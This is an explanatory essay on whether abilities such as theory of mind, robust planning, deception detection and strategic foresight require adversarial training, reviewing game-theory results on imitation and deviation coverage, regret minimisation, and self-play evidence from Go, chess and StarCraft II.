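# Which Cognitive Capabilities Require an Adversarial Training Signal?

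## What is an adversarial training signal?

A machine learning system improves by adjusting itself to a signal, such as a score, a set of correct answers or a record of someone else's actions. The signal is adversarial when it comes from another optimiser that gains when the learner fails. For example, a program that learns chess by playing a rival program gets an adversarial signal, while one that learns to name birds from labelled photographs does not.

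Some of the best-known results in AI came out of such contests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, list Go, chess, poker and video games as fields where programs passed human experts by training against copies or past versions of themselves. So it is natural to ask whether some abilities need an opponent. The likeliest candidates involve other minds or hostile conditions:

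- Theory of mind: working out what others believe, want or know, and using it to predict or respond to them.
- Robust planning: planning that still works when somebody picks the conditions, or the opponent, to make it fail.
- Deception detection: noticing that another party is trying to plant a false belief.
- Strategic foresight: choosing actions by anticipating how other decision-makers will respond over several steps.

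### Rewards, records and teachers

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns what it observes into what it does) to collect more reward over time. This doesn't require an opponent. When several agents learn in the same environment, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so each faces conditions that keep changing as the others learn.

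Imitation learning uses no reward. The learner reproduces the choices recorded in demonstrations, such as the moves in human games. In the first stage of training a language model, the demonstrations are a large body of text, and the choice to reproduce is the next word.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger model or program. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used it to teach chess to a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The chess engine Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, and the transformer was trained to predict those 15.3 billion estimates. The largest network never played a game during training and does no explicit search through future moves, but it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the site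 Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

### Losing to the best possible opponent

A game is zero-sum when one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result, the value of the game, whoever sits opposite. Exploitability is the shortfall from that guarantee against the opponent best able to beat you:

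exploitability = (value of the game) − (your average result against a best response to you)

If a win in rock-paper-scissors counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, the value of the game is 0. A player who always throws rock loses 1 per game to an opponent who always throws paper, so the exploitability of "always rock" is 1, the worst possible. A player who throws rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60% loses 0.4 per game to the best response, which is to throw rock every time, winning 60% of games and losing 20%. A player who picks each throw with probability one third averages 0 against any opponent.

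Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, played such strategies in matches of 1,000 rounds against 43 programs from two competitions of the early 2000s. Always-rock lost the full 1,000 to its worst opponent. Uniform random play averaged 0. (Its measured exploitability came out at about 9 per match rather than 0, probably because taking the maximum over noisy estimates inflates the figure.)

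But uniform play also averages 0 against always-rock, the easiest opponent, because it neither wins nor loses on average against anyone. Greenberg, the program that won the second competition, averaged 288 points a match across the whole population, and the opponent that did best against it took less than 4. "Good at rock-paper-scissors" can therefore mean a high average against the opponents a program happens to face or a small loss against its toughest opponent, and the two need separate measurements.

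### Self-play, opponent modelling and rising difficulty

Self-play means training on games between copies of the learner. People often use the term as a synonym for adversarial training, but the game may be cooperative, as in the card game Hanabi. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) tests self-play in a negotiation game where two copies of a language model divide up books, hats and balls. If the copies' items are worth X and Y, the first copy receives X + λY and the second receives Y + λX. At λ = 1 the copies share one goal, at λ = 0 each is rewarded only for its own items, and at λ = −1 the game is zero-sum. All three versions use self-play, but the copies are fully opposed only in the last. With GPT-3.5, now a long-outdated model, self-play raised scores a great deal in the first two versions but produced no improvement against an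 outside opponent in the zero-sum one.

Opponent modelling means predicting a particular opponent's behaviour, beliefs or goals and acting on the prediction. It doesn't require training. Iocaine Powder, which won the first rock-paper-scissors programming competition, is a hand-written program that keeps several running predictions of its opponent's next throw, derives counter-strategies from each, and plays whichever would have done best so far. Plain supervised learning can also supply the predictions. Lanctot and colleagues trained a network on games among 30 rock-paper-scissors programs, and it predicted the throws of programs it had never seen with 56% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. A player can also avoid losing without modelling its opponent, since no opponent can beat uniform random play on average.

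An adaptive curriculum is a set of training tasks whose difficulty rises with the learner's skill. A script that enlarges a maze whenever the learner solves one provides such a curriculum without an adversary, while a chess engine fixed at one setting is an adversary whose difficulty never rises. Zero-sum self-play provides both an adversary and a curriculum, because the opponent is a copy of the learner and improves whenever the learner does. An ablation (an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed) that removes self-play therefore usually removes the rising difficulty too, which makes the results hard to interpret.

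An opponent that stays fixed as the learner improves teaches something different from one that adapts. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) treats the best response to a fixed opponent and the Nash equilibrium as two distinct learning goals. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to an opponent that always plays rock is to always play paper, which wins every training game but loses every game against an opponent that always plays scissors.

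### Where an adversary can get in

The chess transformer never faced an opponent in training, but before calling its skill non-adversarial, we have to check five places where an adversarial signal could have entered.

- A live opponent in training. This is the familiar case, and the opponent need not be a player in a game. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that self-play had found a home in other forms, such as debate between models and judges with an incentive to find mistakes in a model's work.
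- The designer of the training tasks. A second system can earn reward by setting problems that the learner gets wrong. Left alone it would set impossible ones, so researchers normally restrain it in some way.
- Data left by past contests. Records of human games come from people who were trying to beat each other. Human text is full of bargaining, lawsuits, propaganda and lies, along with other people's efforts to see through them.
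- Labels from a program that trained competitively. The learner copies judgements that the program acquired by fighting.
- Search at the moment of decision. A chess engine that looks ahead considers the opponent's strong replies to each of its moves, and so meets a simulated adversary every time it plays.

The chess transformer's training data drew on at least two of these, and probably three. Its positions came from games between humans, and each label came from 50 milliseconds of search by Stockfish 16, which considers the opponent's replies. Ruoss and colleagues write that Stockfish 16 learned from the estimates of an earlier version that used human chess heuristics, but Stockfish's release notes give a different account. According to those notes, Stockfish 14, from 2021, was trained on billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, another engine, which learned by self-play, and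 for Stockfish 19, from 2026, the developers had a Leela network rescore all of their hundreds of billions of training positions. Stockfish 16 came out between those two releases, so some of what the transformer learned very likely came from games Leela played against itself.

Search alone can account for a lot of playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system for board games. The network that proposes AlphaZero's moves was rated 1777 when it played without search, and AlphaZero was rated 2470 when it simulated 400 lines of play before each move.

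### Three meanings of "require"

The claim that chess skill requires an adversary could be true or false of that transformer, depending on what "require" means. Claims about the other abilities are ambiguous in the same way.

In the strict sense, a capability requires an adversarial training signal if nothing else can teach it. A single system that reaches the level with no adversary at any of the five entry points refutes such a claim. Proving the claim is much harder, although for some games there are theorems about deviation coverage, meaning whether the training data show what to do when another player departs from expected play.

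A weaker claim is that other signals can teach the capability but need more data, computation or human labour to do it. Testing this requires comparing training methods given the same resources. A single impressive system trained without an opponent is little evidence for or against it.

A learner can also depend on an adversary indirectly, if it trains without one but its data or teacher needed one. The transformer is an example. This dependence hardly matters to someone who only wants to build a strong chess program, since the labels already exist, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants a system to surpass its teachers or work in a field where nobody has yet held the contests.

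### How to test for each capability

| Capability | Test | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Ask what a person will do when that person knows less or more than the system does; pair the system with partners it did not train with (cross-play) | Average performance |
| Robust planning | Freeze the planner, train an attacker against it, and record how much the attacker wins | Worst case |
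| Deception detection | Freeze the detector, let a liar practise against it, and record how many lies it still catches | Worst case |
| Strategic foresight | Play games of many moves against unfamiliar opponents who react to what the system does | Average performance |

Some of these choices are debatable. Many researchers test deception detection on a fixed collection of lies, but this measures average performance on lies that nobody designed to fool that particular detector. One could also train an attacker against a system with good foresight, but that test would be hard to distinguish from the one for robust planning.

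The worst case is hard to measure in any large game because finding the true best response means working through every possible line of play. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, avoid this by freezing the agent under test. The frozen agent is then part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train an exploiter against it. Their results in Leduc poker, a tiny version of the game, show why estimating the worst case is worthwhile. A near-equilibrium program beat one of their learned agents by only 0.72 per game, but a perfect exploiter could have taken 4.78 from that agent, summed over the two seats, slightly more than from a player who acts at random.

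The same method can track an agent through training. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), an agent learned Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, by self-play. Exploiters earned about 1.0 per round against an early version of the agent and about 0.25 against later versions.

A trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on how much an agent can lose, since a better exploiter might win more. Comparisons between agents can therefore change with the exploiter used. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) compared agents for the board game Diplomacy. Against simple exploiters, two agents that had improved on their own play were harder to exploit than one trained by supervised learning, but the difference was no longer clear with the best exploiters found. Exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong agents from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues point out that a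 strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, and suggest looking at how much training the exploiter needed.

A capability that is tested against an attacker does not necessarily need an attacker in training. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability passes the worst-case test, and anyone can write down that strategy without playing a game.

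### Two starting hypotheses

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) makes the fullest case for competition. It gives the example of someone playing Go alone, placing black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. The solution is to line the edge with stones, and after that there is nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game can occupy people for millennia. On this view, an agent's environment limits how clever it can become, and building ever richer environments by hand is slow. Other learners remove that limit, because each one's progress creates a new problem for the rest. The paper calls the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

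People sometimes overstate their claim. In their account, cooperation also generates autocurricula, because groups have to keep inventing ways to stop members from free-riding. And competition can stop producing new challenges. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, learners may cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back forever.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward in a rich enough environment produces all the abilities we associate with intelligence. On this view, social intelligence needs no special treatment, because an agent that anticipates and influences the other agents in its environment gets more reward. If those agents adapt, it may have to bluff, hide information or randomise. Competition therefore matters in their account only as something that a rich environment may contain. However, their leading example is AlphaZero,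 whose reward was +1 for beating an opponent and −1 for losing to one.

The opposing hypothesis is that predicting rich data is enough. Human text records people guessing at each other's motives, making plans, lying and catching liars. To predict such text well, a system has to capture whatever produced it, so with enough data and a large enough model, it should acquire these abilities. Silver and colleagues grant that one might imagine this working for human abilities. They object that prediction alone gives no principle for choosing actions, and that a system learning from a fixed dataset can only solve problems whose solutions are already largely in the data. In their example, a system is unlikely to learn how to build a nut harvester from footage of squirrels gathering nuts.

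The disagreement is about whether records of past human contests contain enough examples of good play against a hostile opponent. If they do, a predictor can learn from those examples. If the situations that matter have never been recorded, as with an attack designed around this particular system's weaknesses, something has to generate them. Sutskever takes an intermediate position. He told Patel that self-play between competing agents is "too narrow" as a general method and good only for "negotiation, conflict, certain social skills, strategizing". His list is quite close to the four capabilities at issue here, although a method can be useful for a skill without being required for it.

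Commercial language models are a poor test of the prediction hypothesis because outsiders mostly do not know how companies trained them. Stanford University (2025) reported that AI companies averaged 40 out of 100 on that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index, well down from the year before. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), training data remained opaque, and Google, OpenAI, xAI and three other companies scored zero on basic information about their models. Newer models have since replaced the ones the index covered. A company may have used debate, adversarial judges or games between copies of a model without disclosing it. A high score from such a model on a test of theory of mind or foresight therefore shows that a machine can reach that level, but not that it did so without an adversary.

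## When does a learner need to see an opponent's deviations?

Whether predicting human records can replace training against an opponent depends on what the records contain. Theorems about games cover the case of a learner that has watched experts play each other and can copy them. Such a learner may have no example to copy when another player does something that never happened in the experts' games.

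### The value gap and the regret gap

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, study a mediator that recommends actions to several agents, much as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. The mediator learns from records of an expert doing the same job, and doesn't know what each agent wants. Write J_i(σ) for the total reward agent i can expect when everyone follows mediator σ, and σ_E for the expert. The value gap is the most that any agent loses because the learner has replaced the expert:

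value gap = max over i of [J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ)]

This is a sensible score if everyone obeys. But a driver whom the app sends on a long detour may take another road. Let φ be a deviation, meaning a rule for replacing some recommendations with other actions, and let J_i(σ, φ) be what agent i can expect if it deviates in this way while the others obey. The regret of a mediator is the most that any agent can gain by disobeying, and the regret gap compares learner and expert:

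R(σ) = max over i and φ of [J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ)]

regret gap = R(σ) − R(σ_E)

When regret is zero, the recommendations form a correlated equilibrium, which generalizes the Nash equilibrium by allowing a mediator to coordinate the players' choices.

Tang and colleagues split the gain from disobeying the learner into three parts:

J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ) = [J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ_E, φ)] + [J_i(σ_E, φ) − J_i(σ_E)] + [J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ)]

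- The last bracket is ordinary imitation error, with everyone obeying. Better copying shrinks it.
- The middle bracket is what the agent could gain by disobeying the expert. The learner can't change this.
- The opening bracket compares learner and expert after the agent has deviated. The deviation may lead to situations missing from the demonstrations, so good copying does nothing to keep this part small.

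With a single agent, the value gap and the regret gap are equal because no other agent can deviate from the plan. The difficulty therefore arises only when the learner acts among other decision-makers.

### A perfect copy that fails

Their Theorem 4.3 shows that a learner can match the expert exactly in every situation the expert visits and still have a regret gap that grows in proportion to the length of the game. The proof uses a small game in which two agents choose simultaneously among actions 1, 2 and 3 and receive the same reward. Suppose it lasts five steps.

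1. At the start, the expert recommends action 1 to both agents. This leads to a path on which nobody earns anything.
2. If agent 1 plays action 2 instead, the game moves to a side state. The expert's demonstrations never include it.
3. In the side state the expert would recommend action 3 to both. Play then returns to the unrewarded path, whatever agent 1 does on its own.
4. The learner, which has never seen the side state, recommends action 1 to both. If agent 1 plays action 2 again, the game enters a path that pays 1 at each of the three remaining steps.

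The value gap is 0, because the learner and expert behave identically when everyone obeys. Nobody can gain by disobeying the expert, but agent 1 can gain 3 by disobeying the learner, so the regret gap is 3. In a game of H steps, the regret gap is H − 2. More demonstrations would not reduce it, because they would only repeat the same path.

The agents in this example share their reward, so agent 1's disobedience makes both of them better off. The example shows that the learner has failed to reproduce an equilibrium, but not that an adversary could hurt it. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) covers the adversarial case with a zero-sum game in which every method that works from fixed demonstrations fails, even with infinitely many demonstrations and full knowledge of where each action leads.

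A follow-up, *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025), uses only three states. Player 2 first chooses between a quiet state, where nobody wins anything, and an arena, where both players pick heads or tails. The payoffs below are made-up numbers for a game with this structure. Each is player 1's gain and player 2's loss.

| | Player 2 picks heads | Player 2 picks tails |
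|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks heads | 7 | −5 |
| Player 1 picks tails | −1 | 3 |

In the arena, an expert player 1 picks heads a quarter of the time and wins an average of 1 per game, whatever player 2 picks. Player 2 would therefore lose an average of 1 by entering, so an expert player 2 stays out. A learner that copies player 1 from records of expert games has no data on the arena and has to guess how to play there. If it picks heads and tails equally often, the default in the cloning method that Freihaut and colleagues analyse, player 2 can enter, always pick tails, and win an average of 1 per game.

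Entering the arena is a blunder against the expert but a winning move against the copy. So the records have to cover departures that would work only against a flawed copy, as well as those a sensible opponent might try against an expert. Freihaut and colleagues prove that without this wider coverage, any method using fixed records will in some game have an expected Nash gap (the sum of the two players' exploitability) of at least (H − 1)/60, however many records it has.

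### One missing cell

Those learners see the experts' moves but not their payoffs. Adding the payoffs helps but doesn't remove the problem. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, consider a learner that has to find a Nash equilibrium from a fixed dataset of moves and rewards, without playing. Data that cover the equilibrium aren't enough in a zero-sum game, although data that cover the best policy are enough for a single agent, because it can be pessimistic about everything it hasn't seen.

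The proof uses a game with four cells. The row player wants a high number and the column player wants a low one. The dataset has unlimited examples of three cells and none of the fourth.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Down | ? | 0.75 |

If the missing number is 0, the equilibrium is up and left. The row player would fall to 0 by switching to down, and the column player would concede 0.5 by switching to right. If the missing number is 1, the equilibrium is down and right, since the row player would get only 0.5 by switching to up and the column player would concede 1 by switching to left. The data include both candidate equilibria but don't determine which one is real. Each player's best hedge is to choose each action with probability 0.5, which leaves it 0.125 short of its guarantee in either game. Extra data on the three known cells won't reduce that shortfall.

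Cui and Du prove that the data must cover every pairing in which one player keeps to the equilibrium and the other takes any action. This coverage is also sufficient, because their algorithm, which makes pessimistic estimates for both players, then approaches the equilibrium as the data grow. The requirement is often far smaller than covering every possible pairing. If each player has 10 actions and the equilibrium uses one action each, the data must cover 19 of the 100 pairings. In rock-paper-scissors, the data must cover all nine because the equilibrium uses every throw.

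Later work has extended the condition. According to *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), it is also necessary and sufficient in games that aren't zero-sum, and *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) adapts it to games with private information. However, Chen and Zhang (2026) point out in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* that the condition is circular, since one must already know the equilibrium to check whether the data are good enough to find it. They propose requiring coverage of departures from a known reference policy instead, which one can check.

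### Filling the gap without an enemy

Tang and colleagues offer two remedies. One of them, MALICE, is for demonstrations that include every state, even if some appear only rarely. Ordinary copying gives little weight to rare states, and its regret gap can reach the order of εuH/β, where ε is the copying error, u is how much reward one wrong step can lose, H is the length of the game and β is the rarest state's share of the data. If β is 0.001, dividing by it makes the bound 1,000 times larger. MALICE simulates the game with one agent deviating and gives more weight to the expert's recorded choices in the states that come up. It does this for each possible deviation and trains on whichever one leaves the learner worst off. This reduces the bound to the order of εuH.

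BLADES drops the requirement on the data but needs an expert it can query. It also simulates deviations, asks the expert what to recommend in each state they lead to, and trains on the answers. In the five-step game, simulating agent 1's switch to action 2 leads to the side state. The expert recommends action 3 for both agents there, and training on that answer corrects the learner's mistake.

Neither method needs a live adversary, since the deviating agent follows a rule from a list without learning or optimizing a reward. The list is a practical obstacle, however, because its length grows exponentially with the number of states. In a game with 72 states and four actions, there are about 2 × 10^43 ways to pick one action per state. One could also object that training on the worst deviation amounts to simulating an adversary.

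The two papers by Freihaut and colleagues test that objection more cleanly. All three of their algorithms query an expert and avoid the exponential list, but they differ in how they choose which situations to query.

- MAIL-BRO assumes a device that supplies the strongest opponent against the current learner.
- MURMAIL trains an explorer whose reward is highest where the learner's choices differ most from the expert's.
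- MAIL-WARM trains explorers to reach each state at each step of the game, with no reward for the learner's mistakes, and then copies the expert's choices along the way.

MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL use an adversarial signal in the full sense, because the other optimiser gains where the learner fails. MAIL-WARM doesn't, and it has the best guarantee of the three. Under the bounds, halving the learner's remaining error takes about 256 times as many questions to the expert with MURMAIL, 16 times with MAIL-BRO and 4 times with MAIL-WARM. In an experiment on a 3×3 grid where two players race to a corner, plain copying never eliminated its Nash gap, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer questions than MURMAIL to shrink it.

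This is about as close as theory comes to an ablation of the adversary, and removing the adversary helped, partly because MURMAIL has to train a new explorer every time the learner changes. But the games are tiny, and the bound for MAIL-WARM grows with the cube of the number of states, so visiting everything soon becomes impossible in larger games. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that in large games no dataset can fully cover a policy and all one-sided departures from it. The learner then needs some way to choose which departures to study, and an adversary that does this could justify the extra training.

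### Poker without a model of the opponent

Regret minimisation, the technique behind the strongest poker programs of the 2010s, requires neither an expert nor any knowledge of who the opponent will be. A player's regret for an action is how much better it would have done in past rounds by always choosing that action. Suppose a program throws rock and loses to paper, scoring −1. Paper would have scored 0, so its regret for paper is 1. Scissors would have scored 1, so its regret for scissors is 2. Under a rule called regret matching, the program picks each action in proportion to its positive regret, so it next throws paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Its opponent is a copy following the same rule. Each copy's probabilities keep changing, but its average over all rounds approaches one third for each throw, which is the equilibrium.

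Let u be player 1's average score over many rounds, and suppose neither copy has average regret above ε. Then no fixed strategy would have earned player 1 more than u + ε against player 2's past play, so player 2's average strategy limits player 1 to u + ε. Likewise, no fixed strategy for player 2 would have held player 1's average score below u − ε against player 1's past play, so player 1's average strategy guarantees at least u − ε. The Nash gap of the two average strategies is therefore at most 2ε, and it goes to zero as regret does.

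Poker has hidden cards and an enormous number of decision points. Counterfactual regret minimisation tallies regret separately at each one, weighted by the chance that the cards and the opponent's play would lead there if the player tried to reach it. The program therefore keeps improving its play in situations that its current strategy avoids. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta used a version of this method to essentially solve two-player limit Texas hold'em. Even a perfect opponent would win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand from their program, Cepheus.

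The method never predicts what a particular opponent believes or will do. This is good evidence that unexploitable play in a two-player zero-sum game doesn't require opponent modelling. The method still uses an adversarial signal, because it trains by zero-sum self-play.

In a small game even that is unnecessary. Linear programming, a standard calculation, can find the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors by treating the opponent as a list of three moves to check. It chooses the probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors that make the worst result against any of those moves as good as possible.

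The guarantee holds only for two players with opposed interests, because the argument above relies on one number, u, to describe both players' results. With more players or mixed motives, players who minimise regret reach only a coarse correlated equilibrium, where nobody gains by rejecting the joint plan before seeing their own part in it, but someone may gain afterwards. The practical algorithm in Chen and Zhang's paper has the same limit in these games. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, note that finding a Nash equilibrium of a general payoff table is PPAD-complete even for two players, which means researchers think the problem has no fast solution.

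A Nash equilibrium also protects a player less outside two-player zero-sum games. Driving on the left is an equilibrium and so is driving on the right, but someone who learned to drive on the left with copies of themselves will crash in France. Such a player has to find out what the others are doing, so the argument that a learner can do without opponent models doesn't apply. Self-play can still work well without a theoretical guarantee. Pluribus, a program trained through self-play, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Diplomacy is even further from the two-player zero-sum case, because its seven players make and break alliances.

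### Is coverage the real requirement?

These results suggest that a learner needs deviation coverage, and that an adversary is one way to get it. Coverage requires the learner both to reach the unusual situation and to find out what to do there.

| Method | How the learner reaches unusual situations | How it finds the right move | Adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MALICE | The expert's records include every state | Recorded choices | Simulated at most |
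| BLADES | It simulates each deviation in turn | The expert answers | Simulated at most |
| MAIL-WARM | Explorers visit every state they can | The expert answers | No |
| MURMAIL | An explorer looks for the learner's errors | The expert answers | Yes |
| Regret minimisation in self-play | A copy moves towards whatever wins | Rewards of the game | Yes |
| Linear programming | The calculation lists every move | Known payoffs | No |

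Training against an adversary isn't enough if the adversary doesn't expose the learner to the deviations it will later face. A learner that trains only against rock learns to play paper, and still loses to scissors. Even strong self-play can leave weaknesses. Attackers have beaten superhuman Go programs by steering them into positions they handled badly.

Reaching these situations without learning what to do there shouldn't be enough either. Tang and colleagues analyse inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner practises in the game and adjusts until its behaviour is indistinguishable from the expert's. Practice lets the learner see where its own actions lead, which greatly reduces errors when there is only one agent. But the learner isn't shown what the expert would do in states the expert rarely visits, and its worst-case regret gap is no better than that of plain copying.

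Coverage should also stop mattering when an opponent can't gain by deviating. Bergerault and colleagues prove something close to this for experts with dominant strategies, meaning strategies that are best whatever the others do. With n players, a copying error of ε and a discount factor γ (which sets how much future rewards count), no player can gain more than 2nε/(1 − γ)² by deviating from the copied strategies. For two players, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.4, compared with a worst possible gain of 20. An opponent can still lead the learner into unfamiliar situations, but gains little by doing so.

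The criterion doesn't show which source of coverage is easiest to obtain. Experts who can answer unlimited questions are rare, and the ones in these experiments were programs that had already solved the game by working out the best play for both sides. Creating the expert had therefore already involved an adversary. Self-play needs only the rules and a score, which is a large advantage in a field with no expert.

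### Learners that generalise

The impossibility results are all worst-case results: they show that the learner fails in at least one game, not that it fails in most. Their proofs rely on unseen states that have nothing useful in common with the seen ones. If a new state does resemble a seen one, a neural network may recognise the similarity and respond correctly.

Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, work out when this is possible. They describe each state and action by a list of features. The demonstrations must then cover the features that a deviation would produce, but they need not include the state itself. On the 3×3 grid, they tried plain copying with three sets of features. It remained exploitable when every state had its own label and when the features were based on the players' relative positions. With features from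 a linear neural network, the Nash gap fell to zero with the same kind of expert data and no adversary.

That didn't carry over to slightly larger games. A deep network that copied perfect play at noughts and crosses, which has only a few thousand positions, was still exploitable. It stopped being exploitable when Viano and colleagues added an explorer that sought out unfamiliar positions and a perfect solver that labelled them. They ran the same comparison in Connect Four, where the first player can always force a win. Playing first against an opponent trained to beat it, the network trained with the explorer won 21% of games, while the plain copy won none. Against the noisiest version of the solver, the network trained with the explorer won 97% and the plain copy won 54%. So generalisation can replace coverage, but one can't assume that it will, and even the network trained with the explorer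 usually failed to win against an opponent trained to beat it.

Language models also differ from these learners in their training data. The theorems assume records of equilibrium play, but human records contain many deviations along with good replies, because people make mistakes and others punish them. The grandmaster-level chess transformer had even better data, because Stockfish had scored every legal move in each position, including blunders. Varied records seem to help. When Freihaut and colleagues mixed data from several equilibria in one of the grid experiments, plain copying became less exploitable, though it never reached equilibrium.

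The theorems therefore leave open whether a model trained on human text is exploitable. They imply that more text of the same kind may not help, and that the model is most likely to be weak in situations that no recorded player had a reason to create. The number of such situations is hard to estimate in advance. For negotiation or deception, nobody knows what equilibrium play looks like, so we can't check whether the text covers deviations from it.

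## What do game-playing systems lose without self-play?

The theorems concern tiny games, where it is possible to check every deviation. The evidence for large games comes from experiments between 2017 and 2024, in which researchers trained Go, StarCraft II and chess programs with and without self-play and measured how well the programs played. These programs are old, but their training is well documented, so we can trace what each one learned from.

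Most of the results are Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into points. On the usual scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of games. Each experiment has its own zero point, so ratings can be compared only within the same experiment.

### Go: human games or self-play

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with the rules of Go and random play. Its training repeats a loop:

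1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each move a probability, and estimates who will win.
2. A search uses the network to explore 1,600 lines of play. The moves it settles on are usually much stronger than the network's own suggestions.
3. The program plays the search's choices for both sides until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. The improved network then guides the next search.

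To see what this loop added, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves in human games from KGS, a server for amateur players. They trained each network for about three days, then tested both on professional games.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won (mean squared error) | 0.207 | 0.177 |

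The player trained on human games was stronger at the start, but the self-play player was beating it within 24 hours. Self-play had therefore produced a program that was worse at guessing what a professional would do, but better at judging who was winning. (One sentence in the paper has the second result the other way round, but the paper's own table of errors shows self-play ahead.)

AlphaGo Zero found several joseki, the standard corner sequences of professional play, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. This is good evidence that self-play can discover strategies beyond those in human demonstrations. Human beginners learn early about ladders, a type of capture that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

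The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the opponent, though, because removing self-play also removed other advantages. The human records came from amateurs and gave only one move per position, while the search gave a probability for every move. The human-trained network also had a fixed set of games, while the self-play network kept getting new ones. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from playing an improving opponent and how much came from learning the results of a search.

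AlphaGo Zero's most famous results are even less useful for showing what self-play contributes, because the opponents had also trained by self-play. DeepMind (2017) announced that AlphaGo Zero had beaten an earlier champion-level version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. That version had learned from human games before it used self-play, and it had an older network design. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same set of games, the newer design added about 1,200 Elo points. A larger AlphaGo Zero also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and had some handcrafted features. These matches suggest that a Go program can do without human data.

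### StarCraft II needed human games too

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map, and each sees only the area near their own units. A player has roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a game lasts thousands of steps. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained DeepMind's AlphaStar for this game in two phases (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019).

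In the imitation phase, AlphaStar's agents learned to copy 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then 16,000 wins by much stronger players. After this phase, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players on the official server. It then spent 44 days in a league, a growing population of agents that train against one another, and finished above 99.8% of players. Its in-game rating rose from 3,699 to between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played.

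Training in the league raised the agent from a good amateur, the level it reached through imitation alone, to a grandmaster. Vinyals and colleagues also tried removing the human data, in a simplified setting with one map and one race. They rated the agents against a fixed set of test opponents.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Self-play from scratch, no human games | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
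| Imitation, then self-play | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting away from human play | 1400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies sampled from human games | 1540 |

Agents trained from scratch by self-play did worse than the game's own "Very Easy" bot, which was rated 418. Even when agents had first learned to imitate humans, ordinary self-play added only 84 points, which on this scale means winning about 58% of games against the agent trained only by imitation. Most of the improvement appeared only when training kept pulling the agents back towards human strategies.

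Vinyals and colleagues explain this as a problem of exploration. If an agent that has learned to fight with ground units tries building aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so it gives them up. Finding out that aircraft are good takes a precise series of actions over thousands of steps, which random experiments almost never produce. An opponent that also knows nothing about aircraft doesn't help. Records of human games solve the problem by showing which strategies are worth learning to play well.

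This is nearly the reverse of Go, where removing human data did no visible harm. These experiments stopped after 10 billion steps, so self-play from scratch might eventually work in StarCraft II with much more computation. But an adversary doesn't guarantee discovery within a realistic computation budget.

### Why AlphaStar trained with specialised rivals

The league contains three types of agent. Main agents play against themselves and against past members of the league, mostly those they find hardest to beat. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents. League exploiters look for strategies that nobody in the league can handle. Vinyals and colleagues compared leagues with different members:

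| League | Rating of the main agents | Score of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1824 | 62% |

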